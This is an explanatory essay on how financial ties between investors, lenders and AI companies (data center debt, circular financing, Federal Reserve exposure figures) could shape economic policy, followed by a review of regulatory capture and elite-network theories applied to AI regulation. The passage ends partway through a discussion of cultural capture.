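# How close ties between financial elites and AI companies could shape economic policy

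## How finance and AI companies are tied together

Financial elites and AI companies depend on each other through shareholdings, loans, leases, guarantees and personal careers. These ties have multiplied because AI developers now need expensive data centers, electricity and specialized chips, and outside investors pay for much of the construction. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports these figures from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

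Economic policy affects everyone in these deals because governments write the tax, competition and banking rules that help determine the investments' value, and decide whether public money is available when a large borrower fails. Some of the people with the most at stake also fund election campaigns or advise governments. If AI disrupted the economy, officials would have to choose whom to protect, and they would already know many of the people asking for protection.

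### The two groups

The financial elite are the people who decide where large pools of capital go: heads of banks, asset managers, private credit firms and venture funds, along with the largest individual investors. Membership depends on control of the money, which often belongs to someone else, so the group includes the salaried head of an insurance company's lending arm but not a rich heir whose fortune sits untouched in an index fund.

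AI companies are the developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the chip designers and cloud companies they depend on. Large US firms, including Nvidia, the leader, AMD and Broadcom, do most of the chip design, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). The biggest cloud companies, called hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, each of which owns data centers on a national scale. These categories overlap a good deal. Alphabet's Google, for example, develops its own models, works with Broadcom on its own chips, rents out computing and holds shares in Anthropic, a competitor.

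### Shares, loans, leases and guarantees

A share gives its holder a claim on a company's future profits and usually a vote. Venture funds and other large investors buy shares in AI developers years before the public can. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the trading firm Jane Street stood to make $35 billion on Anthropic shares it had bought from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Such an investor has a financial interest in any rule that would raise or lower Anthropic's value.

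Lenders want only to be repaid with interest, and they gain nothing extra if the borrower becomes the most valuable company in the world. Their role in AI has grown because construction costs more than even the largest technology companies can comfortably pay from their own cash. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) put the cost of a single 200-megawatt campus for training models at about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing hardware. The paper cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that hyperscalers' additional computing needs will take about $2.9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2028, with outsiders supplying more than half. About $800 billion of that would be private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and insurers make in place of banks and that are not publicly traded.

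A lease ties a tenant to a landlord for years, and through the landlord to whoever lent the money for the building. Lenders care most about the tenant. Hyperscalers have investment-grade ratings, meaning rating agencies judge them unlikely to default, so a developer with a long lease to a hyperscaler can borrow cheaply. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026. They got their computing through hyperscalers, and in effect paid to use the hyperscalers' creditworthiness as well as their machines.

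A guarantee is a promise to pay if someone else does not, or if an asset sells for less than an agreed price. Guarantees appeal to companies in large part because they cost nothing when signed.

Hyperion, a data center project of about 2 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh examines in detail, involves all four ties. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, covering roughly 90 percent of the $30 billion cost. Meta, the only tenant, has five consecutive four-year leases running from 2029 to 2049, but it may leave when any of them comes up for renewal. If it leaves, the venture puts the property up for sale, and Meta makes up the difference if the price falls short of a guaranteed minimum. The lenders are repaid whether Meta stays or leaves, provided that Meta can pay.

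The venture's debt pays 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The difference comes to over $5 billion over the life of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta gains more than that by keeping the debt off its balance sheet, because stock investors value it as a fast-growing software business and might not if it looked like a builder of heavy infrastructure. US accounting rules let Meta leave out both the future rents and the guarantee, although it is certain to owe one or the other.

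### Circular financing in one invented deal

Outside lenders provide the money for Hyperion. Other deals rely partly on what is usually called circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its own customer, lends to it or guarantees its obligations, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products.

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new stock in an AI developer. The developer signs a five-year, $40 billion lease on a data center, or $8 billion a year. The data center's owner puts in $6 billion of its own money and borrows $24 billion from insurers and private credit funds. It spends $20 billion of the total on the chipmaker's chips and $10 billion on the building and its power supply. To reassure the lenders, the chipmaker guarantees that the chips will sell for at least $5 billion, a quarter of their original price, when the lease ends. The loan carries 8 percent interest,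 and the owner repays it in equal yearly installments. If all goes well, the money moves as follows.

| Who pays | Who receives | Amount | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Developer | $10 billion | New shares |
| Insurers and private credit funds | Data center owner | $24 billion | Loan |
| Data center owner | Chipmaker | $20 billion | Chips |
| Data center owner | Builders and power suppliers | $10 billion | Building and electricity supply |
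| Developer's customers and later investors | Developer | At least $30 billion | AI services, or more new shares |
| Developer | Data center owner | $40 billion | Rent over five years |
| Data center owner | Insurers and private credit funds | About $30 billion | Principal and interest |
| Chipmaker | Data center owner | Nothing | Guarantee, as the chips keep their value |

Everyone involved gains. The lenders earn about $6 billion in interest. The owner puts in $6 billion and keeps about $10 billion of rent, before running costs and tax, as well as the building and the used chips. The chipmaker has sold $20 billion of chips and holds a stake in a growing customer.

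But half of that sale matches money the chipmaker itself supplied through the developer. The chipmaker's $10 billion covers the developer's first 15 months of rent. The other $30 billion of rent has to come from people outside the deal, so the deal is sound only if enough of them want to pay for AI. Until then, the chipmaker's sales figures are weak evidence of demand, because it funded some of that demand itself. The same contracts that share out the profits would also pass losses from one party to the next if the developer stopped paying.

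The proportions are realistic. Two-thirds of the budget goes to chips, as in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, and debt covers 80 percent, the top of the range the paper gives for data center buildings and their power supply. The invented lenders take more risk in one respect, because their loan also pays for chips, which lose value much faster than buildings and have a shorter history as collateral.

Real loops are less tidy and involve more companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces a small one around Cohere, a Canadian developer. Oracle joined Cohere's $270 million funding round in 2023 and supplies the cloud computing Cohere uses to train and run its models. Oracle agreed to buy 30,000 AI chips from AMD, and AMD and Cohere work together to make Cohere's models run well on AMD's chips. On a far larger scale, Nvidia has issued guarantees for its partners that could cost it up to $118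 billion, including up to $105 billion for data center construction for OpenAI. Nvidia had paid nothing under these guarantees by October 25, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), and they take effect only gradually, as the projects are built.

Suppliers have long financed their customers, and the practice is not improper in itself. A chipmaker may understand a developer's prospects better than a bank does. The worry is about incentives. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that an ordinary venture investor presses a young company to spend as little as possible on infrastructure. A hyperscaler that owns part of a developer, by contrast, collects revenue each time the developer spends more. Brian Judge of the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Capital Ethiopia (2026), described a feedback loop in which higher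 valuations and higher investment drive each other. He also cited an estimate by the consulting firm Bain & Company that the industry will need some $2 trillion in new annual revenue to pay for the computing it expects to use by 2030.

### What the Federal Reserve measured

The government had long published little about who was financing the AI boom, as Gomes (2026) complained in August in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*. On November 13, the Fed released a Financial Stability Report, its regular review of weak points in the financial system, with a new section on borrowing for data centers. The main totals measure quite different things.

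| Measure | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, to October | Over $680 billion | New borrowing during the period |
| Publicly traded debt for advanced computing, as of October 2026 | Over $1.1 trillion | Everything still unpaid, whenever the borrower issued it |
| Recorded debt of seven companies | About $800 billion | Debt on the balance sheets of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle |
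| The seven companies' leases that have not begun | Over $1 trillion | Future rent on buildings and equipment not yet in use |
| The seven companies' guarantees and contract commitments | Over $2 trillion | Promises about resale values, and contracts to pay for a minimum quantity whether or not the buyer uses it |
| Exposure of the largest US bank holding companies | Close to $1 trillion | Exposure to large technology firms, data center developers, special-purpose companies, private credit vehicles and utilities |

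Sources differ slightly on when the seven companies' recorded debt would pass $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts it above that level by mid-2026, while Fed Governor Michael Barr, whom Lichtenberg quotes, expected it to pass it before the end of the year.

The column adds up to more than $6 trillion, but that sum is not a reliable total for AI debt because it can count the same money more than once. Suppose a hyperscaler, instead of the developer, had signed the lease in the invented deal. Before the data center opened, $40 billion would appear among the leases and $5 billion among the guarantees. The $24 billion loan would appear as debt if the owner had raised it by selling bonds, and part of it might appear again as bank exposure if a bank had lent to one of the funds that bought the bonds. The total would be at least $69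 billion for a project that cost $30 billion, and it would include both the loan and the rent that repays it.

Another mismatch is that the $680 billion is a flow over ten months, while the $1.1 trillion is the total on one date and already includes much of that flow. The Fed did not discount the leases and commitments, so a dollar due in 14 years counts as a full dollar, though about 50 cents invested today at 5 percent would cover it. The totals also count guarantees at their maximum, and most may never cost anything. For these reasons, the Fed warned that the off-balance-sheet totals are "not directly comparable" with debt.

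The $1.1 trillion total also excludes private credit deals, and the total for the seven companies' leases excludes any that OpenAI signs on its own account. Fed officials said in early December that existing data may miss what banks could lose indirectly through the private credit funds they lend to, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026).

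Borrowing for advanced computing rose from less than 6 percent of the investment-grade debt issued by nonfinancial companies in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026. A fund that bought a proportional share of every such bond in 2026 would have put nearly a third of its money into AI, whether or not its manager had a view on AI. Until this year, the hyperscalers' own cash flow had limited their need to borrow. The riskier slices of data center debt have gone to high-yield bond funds, business development companies (US funds that lend mostly to smaller firms), other private lenders, and life insurers, few of whose policyholders know that they have a stake in a data center.

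Barr said in a speech on November 16 that the off-balance-sheet commitments have grown faster than recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). The Fed's report also drew attention to circular financing. It observed that chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of their chips while also holding shares in the buyers, and may therefore have much more at risk in a downturn than their balance sheets show, according to 樊's Chinese summary of the report, *美联储重磅报告* (2026). None of this shows that a crisis is near. The same report called the banking system sound and resilient, and hyperscalers remain very profitable borrowers.

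### People who belong to both groups

Personal ties between finance and AI companies are harder to trace than financial ones, and there is less evidence about them. The most formal personal ties are board seats. A director helps choose the chief executive, approves large deals and sees the company's private accounts, so a financier on an AI company's board knows things that other lenders and investors do not. Adebayo Ogunlesi, who ran the infrastructure investment arm of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, joined OpenAI's board in January 2025. Some AI executives also used to work in finance. Sarah Friar, whom OpenAI hired as its finance chief in 2024, had worked at Goldman Sachs earlier in her career. Individual cases like these show that personal ties exist, but provide little evidence of how common they are.

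Some people already belong to both groups. Larry Ellison, who founded Oracle and owns about 40 percent of it, is both the dominant figure in an AI company and one of the world's largest individual investors. Mark Zuckerberg has over 60 percent of the votes at Meta. Both figures come from *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), an article for Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Renta is concerned that founders and venture investors have used their position to loosen the rules that bind them. Delaware, where many large US companies have their legal home, changed its corporate law in 2024 to allow early investors special rights over boards. In 2025, after Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had threatened to take their companies elsewhere, the state changed the law again to make it harder for shareholders to challenge deals in which insiders have a personal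 interest. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen has advised President Trump, still moved its legal home to Nevada.

Renta writes as an advocate, and a state that gets part of its revenue from incorporation fees would have had its own reasons to accommodate large companies. Still, investors and founders pressed for changes to the same body of law within about a year, and got them.

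### Three market changes and five views of the response

Three kinds of disruption would force governments to decide how to treat the people in these deals. One is a crash, in which AI shares fall sharply and borrowers cannot repay. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed 23 financial professionals in September and October 2026, 87 percent named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent of the 20 surveyed in the spring. The sample is small, but Fed policymakers have raised similar concerns. At their October meeting, almost all of them raised the danger of disappointing returns on AI investment, and most remarked on fast-growing debt in complex, opaque structures, according to 中财网's *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026), a Chinese report on the minutes. A government facing a crash can lend, offer guarantees, spend, or let companies fail.

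AI could also succeed and shift income from labor (wages) to capital (profits, interest and rent). Suppose a company replaces its call center staff with an AI service at a third of the cost. The money it once paid in wages now goes partly to its owners and partly to the AI developer, which in turn pays the data center's landlord, who pays lenders. The same financial ties that would spread losses in a crash would also pass along these gains. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* records that its spring survey raised labor market risks alongside share prices and debt-financed spending. The usual policy tools for addressing such a shift are taxes, benefits and public ownership of shares.

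The last change is a concentrated market, in which a few companies control something that everybody else has to buy. Chips come closest to this today. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centers. A government might respond by blocking mergers, breaking up companies or making them deal with rivals on fair terms, and each would cost existing shareholders money. These changes can happen together, since a crash that ruined the weaker developers, for instance, would leave the survivors with more of the market.

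Scholars and commentators disagree about what close ties would do to a government's choices. Five views cover most of the argument:

- Regulatory capture: an industry uses lobbying, donations and job offers to steer the rules away from the public interest and toward its own.
- Elite networks: officials and financiers who share schools, boards and friends come to see the economy in the same way, so that no one has to buy a decision.
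- Dependence on business: governments protect large investors because growth, jobs and tax revenue would suffer if the investment stopped, whether or not anybody lobbies.
- The leverage of the state: governments hold the contracts, permits and penalties, and can use them to extract money and favors from companies and their backers.
- Rivalry and voters: rich people and companies want conflicting things, and politicians who side with them lose elections once ordinary voters start paying attention.

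## The view that industries capture their regulators

Economists who expect industries to capture their regulators start from the idea that companies have good reason to fight for rules that benefit them, while the people those rules hurt seldom have much reason to fight back.

### Why a small group can beat a large one

Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When people share an interest, each benefits from a victory whether or not they helped win it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others, and in a large group nearly everyone does. A small group organizes more easily because one member's share of the benefit may be big enough to justify paying for the whole campaign alone. Olson thought large groups organize mainly when they can compel people to join or offer something that only members receive, such as cheap insurance.

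Suppose a proposed rule would bring five AI companies $1 billion each and cost 130 million households $50 each. The companies would gain $5 billion and the households would lose $6.5 billion, a net loss to society of $1.5 billion. Suppose a $20 million lobbying campaign would raise the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. The better odds would be worth $100 million to each company, so any one of them would pay for the campaign even if the other four gave nothing.

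An equally effective campaign against the rule would be worth $650 million to households, more than 30 times its cost. But each household would gain only $5, and would gain it whether or not it contributed. A household that gave $20 would supply a millionth of the budget and be $20 poorer. Only the companies have reason to organize, so the rule may well pass.

Large shareholders are in much the same position as the companies. Jane Street's $35 billion gain on Anthropic, for example, would grow by at least $350 million if a rule raised Anthropic's value by 1 percent. Lenders would benefit only if the rule made repayment more likely.

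In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler treated regulation as something industries obtain from politicians in exchange for votes and money. An industry may want subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on substitutes for its product, or fixed prices. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

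Stigler's best-known evidence came from trucking. By the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks. Railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks and wanted low limits, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler compared each state's limits with the number of trucks on its farms, the average length of a rail shipment and the quality of the roads. Limits were higher where farmers had more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail shipments traveled so far that trucks posed little threat to the railroads. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation among states in limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

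The pattern fits Stigler's theory, but other explanations are possible. A state that only wanted to protect its highways would also allow heavier trucks on better roads. The farmers, a rival interest, sometimes beat the railroads. Later events also counted against the strongest form of the claim. Congress freed airline fares and routes in 1978 and opened trucking to new competitors in 1980, over the objections of most airlines, the trucking companies and the truckers' union.

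### Why industry rarely gets everything

Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why an industry might win less from regulation than it wanted. In Peltzman's model, a politician wants as much support as possible. Higher prices gain support from the industry, which earns more, and lose support among consumers, who pay more. The politician raises the price until adding another dollar would lose as much support as it gained.

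A hypothetical example shows where that point lies. A product costs $20 to make, and buyers purchase 100 units minus one for each dollar of the price. Competition would hold the price at $20, leaving no profit. A monopolist would charge $60, sell 40 units and make $1,600. Suppose the politician gains one unit of support for each dollar of industry profit and loses 40 units for each dollar that the price rises above $20.

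| Price | Industry profit | Support gained | Support lost | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $40 | $1,200 | 1,200 | 800 | 400 |
| $60 | $1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |

The politician does best at $40, where the industry gets three-quarters of the monopoly profit. The last few dollars of a price rise add little to profit but annoy consumers as much as the first few. The politician therefore keeps the price below the monopoly level whenever consumers have any political weight, so Peltzman's model predicts that industries usually get a good deal but almost never the full monopoly profit.

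Peltzman also predicted that regulators would favor producers more in a depression and consumers more in a boom, because a politician does best by spreading losses and windfalls between the two groups. He was writing about regulated prices, so the prediction may not apply to AI. If it does, officials would be most generous to AI companies and their backers just after a crash, and most willing to tax or restrain them while profits were soaring.

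Stigler and Peltzman took an industry's resources as given. Luigi Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, asked where those resources come from. A company can use money to gain political power, then use that power to protect its money and make more. Zingales called this a "Medici vicious circle," after the banking family that came to rule Florence. The five companies in the example would enter the next political fight with $5 billion more. Zingales argued that the circle is not inevitable and that its strength depends on factors such as campaign finance law, the independence of courts and the state of the press. But the circle is a reason to worry about concentrated markets even when prices are low, because the profits can also pay for influence.

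### Capture through information

An industry can also influence officials through what it knows. An agency writing rules for advanced AI needs to learn what the models can do, which safeguards work and how much testing costs, and the developers usually find out first. If the agency relies on them, the facts they choose to share will shape how it understands the problem and the possible remedies, even if nobody lies or pays anyone.

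An early study of AI policy suggested that this route mattered more than donations. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, most of them in the United States. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The channels of influence that came up most often were these:

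| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Offering a company's voluntary safety policy as the model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying by trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research, or supplying computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details about a model or its training data |
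| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence on policy by way of the press |

Only four of the experts called donations and gifts an important channel of influence. Influence through status is a form of cultural capture, in which officials adopt an industry's outlook without being bribed or threatened.

Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured at that point, though many worried about the industry's influence. The majority feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. In the classic account, which Dickinson (2026) applies to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*, companies such as Google and Facebook instead help write technology rules that keep out smaller rivals. Only three interviews mentioned companies using AI policy to hold back competitors. One economist remarked that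 regulatory barriers hardly matter in a business where a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

The interview counts record which channels experts noticed but are weak evidence of how well each one worked. The interviews also took place before the AI industry's heaviest election spending. The experts talked mainly about developers, companies that deploy AI, and trade associations, so the study provides little evidence about banks, insurers or private credit firms.

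Written comments on proposed rules show more directly what information reaches regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and counted the sources each cited. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of equal length, which we would not expect if businesses were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, and relied more on legal and government sources.

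This is good evidence against one version of information capture, in which companies flood the public record. It cannot rule out influence elsewhere, because a company with access to officials has less need to persuade them in public. Tran and colleagues make a similar point about the industry's advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

Companies can also publish a full proposal before lawmakers draft their own. In 2026, OpenAI published a plan for governing advanced AI, and Anthropic published its own eight days later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI's plan for giving far more detail on preemption (the overriding of state laws) than on how to measure risks or who would assess them. A lawmaker who starts from such a plan inherits its priorities and has to find someone else to supply the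 missing details.

### Counting capture in the news

In 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched much more broadly for capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* lists 27 mechanisms of corporate influence and looks for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had gathered because the stories concerned regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, between late 2023 and early 2025. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none.

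Two researchers labeled each article separately. Their labels matched exactly for 21 articles, overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35. The pairs then discussed their differences and dropped any labels they could not agree on. So much initial disagreement suggests that applying the categories takes a good deal of judgment.

This kind of coding can show the range of tactics that journalists report and which arguments tend to appear alongside them. The most common argument, in 16 percent of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. But the coding cannot show how common each tactic really is, especially lobbying, which reporters rarely see. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 selected articles and 3 percent of the Reuters sample, a gap probably due more to how the articles were chosen than to how much lobbying took place.

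An instance in the count also does not amount to a captured policy. The list of mechanisms includes hyping a technology, complaining about unfair rules and disregarding existing laws. A company that ignores copyright law may do real harm, but it has not changed the law. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish a causal link between the mechanisms and what regulators later did.

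### A standard of proof

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, objected that scholars and commentators were too quick to diagnose capture whenever an industry liked a rule. They set a stricter standard, under which anyone alleging capture should establish:

- a public interest that can be identified, and that others can dispute with evidence;
- a policy that departs from that public interest in the industry's favor;
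- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused a good part of the departure.

The last requirement is usually the hardest to meet, since officials may have reached the same decision for reasons of their own. Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, in which regulation is worse for the public than no regulation, from weak capture, in which it still does some good but less than it should.

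### The EU AI Act and its loosening

Industry tried hard to shape the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, which took effect in August 2024. One expert told Wei and colleagues that 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. Companies pushed for a broad exemption for open-source models, and for higher computing thresholds so that fewer models would count as advanced. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became an adviser to and shareholder in the French developer Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from some of the rules.

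The result was a compromise. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks, but it partly exempts open-source models. Peltzman's model would roughly predict this compromise, but that does not prove that companies captured the law. The Act's stated purposes include encouraging the use of AI as well as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, so a concession to developers may serve one purpose at the expense of another. The French, German and Italian governments had also opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, partly because they wanted successful AI companies of their own. Mistral's lobbying may have helped shape France's position or only reinforced a view that officials already held.

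The case for capture is stronger for later events. A code of practice was supposed to explain how developers could comply with the Act. Critics cited by Birhane and colleagues say the drafts grew weaker and the last one made human rights protections optional. In November 2025, after industry had called for simpler rules, the Commission proposed delaying the obligations for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

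Here the public interest is fairly clear, because the EU had already written it into law, and the delay favored the companies that would have had to comply. The cause of the delay is less certain. The bodies writing the technical standards were behind schedule, and companies would have struggled to follow rules whose details did not exist. European leaders were also worried about slow growth and about falling behind the United States and China. The timing alone does not establish capture. A critic would need evidence that, without the industry's campaign, the Commission would have kept to the original timetable or chosen a shorter delay. Internal drafts and records of meetings might provide that evidence.

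### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic (2026) had published a framework in June setting out what it thought the law should require. The draft is therefore an unusually good test case, because critics could compare it with the company's idea of the public interest rather than their own.

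| Issue | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding state laws | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| Who may evaluate models | Evaluators who meet published standards, and perhaps hold a license | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
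| Who pays the evaluators | Government or a shared fund, to keep them independent of any one developer | The developer may pay, so long as the fee does not depend on the result |
| Stopping a dangerous model | A range of options, from direct action by an agency to a lawsuit | Commerce must persuade a federal court |

The draft is weaker on evaluators and state law. It takes an approach to stopping a model that the framework had allowed for, but adds demanding conditions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

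Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, and found the draft much weaker overall, though better on security and on the risks of automated AI research. Under the draft, a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how doing so might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

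Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, gave a more innocent account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length and then attacks in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law. He said that the damage and injury thresholds came from California law, and that some members of Congress would hesitate to support any bill that did not limit regulation somewhere. He promised clearer language on preemption and agreed that the bar for blocking a model should not be so high that the government could never use the power.

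Both accounts may be partly true. Congressional offices that wanted draft language got it from a company that the law would regulate, which is how capture through information would begin. But the draft does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Congress has not passed it and so there is no captured policy. It shows what one company was willing to propose in private, before publicity pushed the company to retreat, at least in part. The case for capture would be much stronger if Congress passed an AI safety law whose rules on evaluators and on blocking models were closer to Anthropic's draft than to the FRONTIER Act, and if legislators' records showed that the wording came from the company.

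### Useful information and other organized groups

Defenders of industry involvement reply that companies often give regulators true information that nobody else has. Wei and colleagues accept this, and count industry influence as capture only when it leads to a policy against the public interest. One former congressional staffer described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former officials who had worked on cybercrime, and who mixed real expertise with points that suited the company. A regulator who refused to listen to them would have lost the expertise too.

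Companies also sometimes ask for rules that bind them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that the company had helped to pass AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and now wanted more serious and binding regulation. A company can sincerely support such rules and still benefit from them, for instance if they require competitors to do what it already does. The company's proposed framework would at least have exempted small companies, since it covered only developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research and development spending.

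Industry expertise is a better reason to consult companies than to let them write the rules. The argument from expertise is also weaker when outsiders can check what companies say, and in the public comments on AI rules, outsiders cited more research than companies did.

Another reply is that other groups besides AI companies are organized enough to capture AI policy. Olson's logic applies to any small group with a lot at stake, and Stigler's 1971 paper also examined occupational licensing, which professions can use to keep out competitors. In 2025, Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, with the support of the state's association of social workers, and the ban protects therapists' income as well as their patients. Donors can be influential too. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying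 for AI advisers in congressional offices through a fellowship program. The foundation's supporters thought this supplied expertise that Congress lacked, while its critics thought it gave too much attention to catastrophic risks.

Neither case proves capture, for the same reasons that the AI companies' lobbying does not. Patients may well be safer with human therapists, and Congress did need people who understood AI. But the same standard of proof should apply to therapists and philanthropists as to Anthropic and Mistral. The AI companies and their investors have more money at stake, which gives them far more reason to keep trying to influence regulation.

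## The view that shared networks and beliefs shape policy

Sociologists who study elite networks think that officials often favor large companies without being pressed to, because these officials have spent their careers among the people who run those companies and already see the economy in much the same way. Capture, by contrast, requires an industry to act, whether by lobbying, donating or drafting a bill.

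### Agreement without a conspiracy

C. Wright Mills, a sociologist at Columbia University, gave the best-known version of this view in *The Power Elite* (1956). Mills argued that the biggest decisions in the United States had passed to the leaders of the large corporations, the military and the executive branch of the federal government. Many of these leaders came from similar families and schools, and they moved easily between the three institutions. A general might become a company director, or a corporate lawyer might become a cabinet secretary.

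Mills thought that members of the elite tended to agree on the main questions without plotting together, because they had risen through similar institutions, judged newcomers by similar standards and promoted those who met them. In his view, Congress and the interest groups around it fought mostly over lesser matters.

In *Who Rules America?* (1967) and later books, G. William Domhoff studied where elites reach agreement on policy. He traced who attended the same private schools, joined the same clubs and sat on the same company boards, and then who funded and attended the foundations, think tanks and discussion groups that produce policy ideas. A foundation built on a corporate fortune might fund a study, which the researchers then discuss with executives at a group such as the Council on Foreign Relations. Some of the researchers later take government jobs and bring the ideas with them.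 By the time a bill reaches Congress, executives and experts have settled much of the argument in discussions that rarely include labor unions.

Michael Useem's *The Inner Circle* (1984) focused on the minority of executives who sit on the boards of several large companies. Olson's logic implies that big business as a whole should be hard to organize, and Useem thought these executives helped to solve that problem. A director of a bank, a manufacturer and a retailer learns what suits large companies in general, and gains standing by speaking for all of them. Useem found that such directors were more likely than other executives to serve on government advisory bodies in both the United States and Britain. Adebayo Ogunlesi, the BlackRock financier who joined OpenAI's board, fits Useem's description of these directors well.

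### Wall Street's outlook in Washington

The financial crisis of 2008 revived economists' interest in these ideas. Johnson (2009), in *The Quiet Coup*, argued that American finance had become an oligarchy like those in emerging economies. Simon Johnson had recently been chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, which often has to deal with such groups when it lends to countries in crisis. Wall Street gave heavily to campaigns and exchanged staff with the government, but Johnson thought its greatest asset was a belief, common among Washington insiders, that large banks and free-flowing capital were crucial to the country's place in the world. Because of this belief, he argued, the industry at the height of its influence did not need to buy favors as a tobacco company might.

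Johnson blamed this mixture of money, friendships and ideology for a decade of deregulation and for the government's gentle treatment of the banks afterward. He proposed nationalizing the troubled banks and breaking them up, which he thought IMF veterans would recommend if they saw the figures without the country's name. Johnson and the legal scholar James Kwak expanded the argument in *13 Bankers* (2010), named after the bank chiefs who met President Obama at the White House in March 2009.

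The same history also has a more innocent explanation. Many respected economists believed that freer financial markets would make credit cheaper and easier to get, and they may simply have persuaded regulators. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) accepted much of this objection, acknowledging that reasonable people could disagree about most of the policies at the time and that a bad outcome does not prove that a decision was bad. He therefore asked only why regulators who faced several plausible theories so regularly chose the one that the banks preferred. He suggested three channels of cultural capture.

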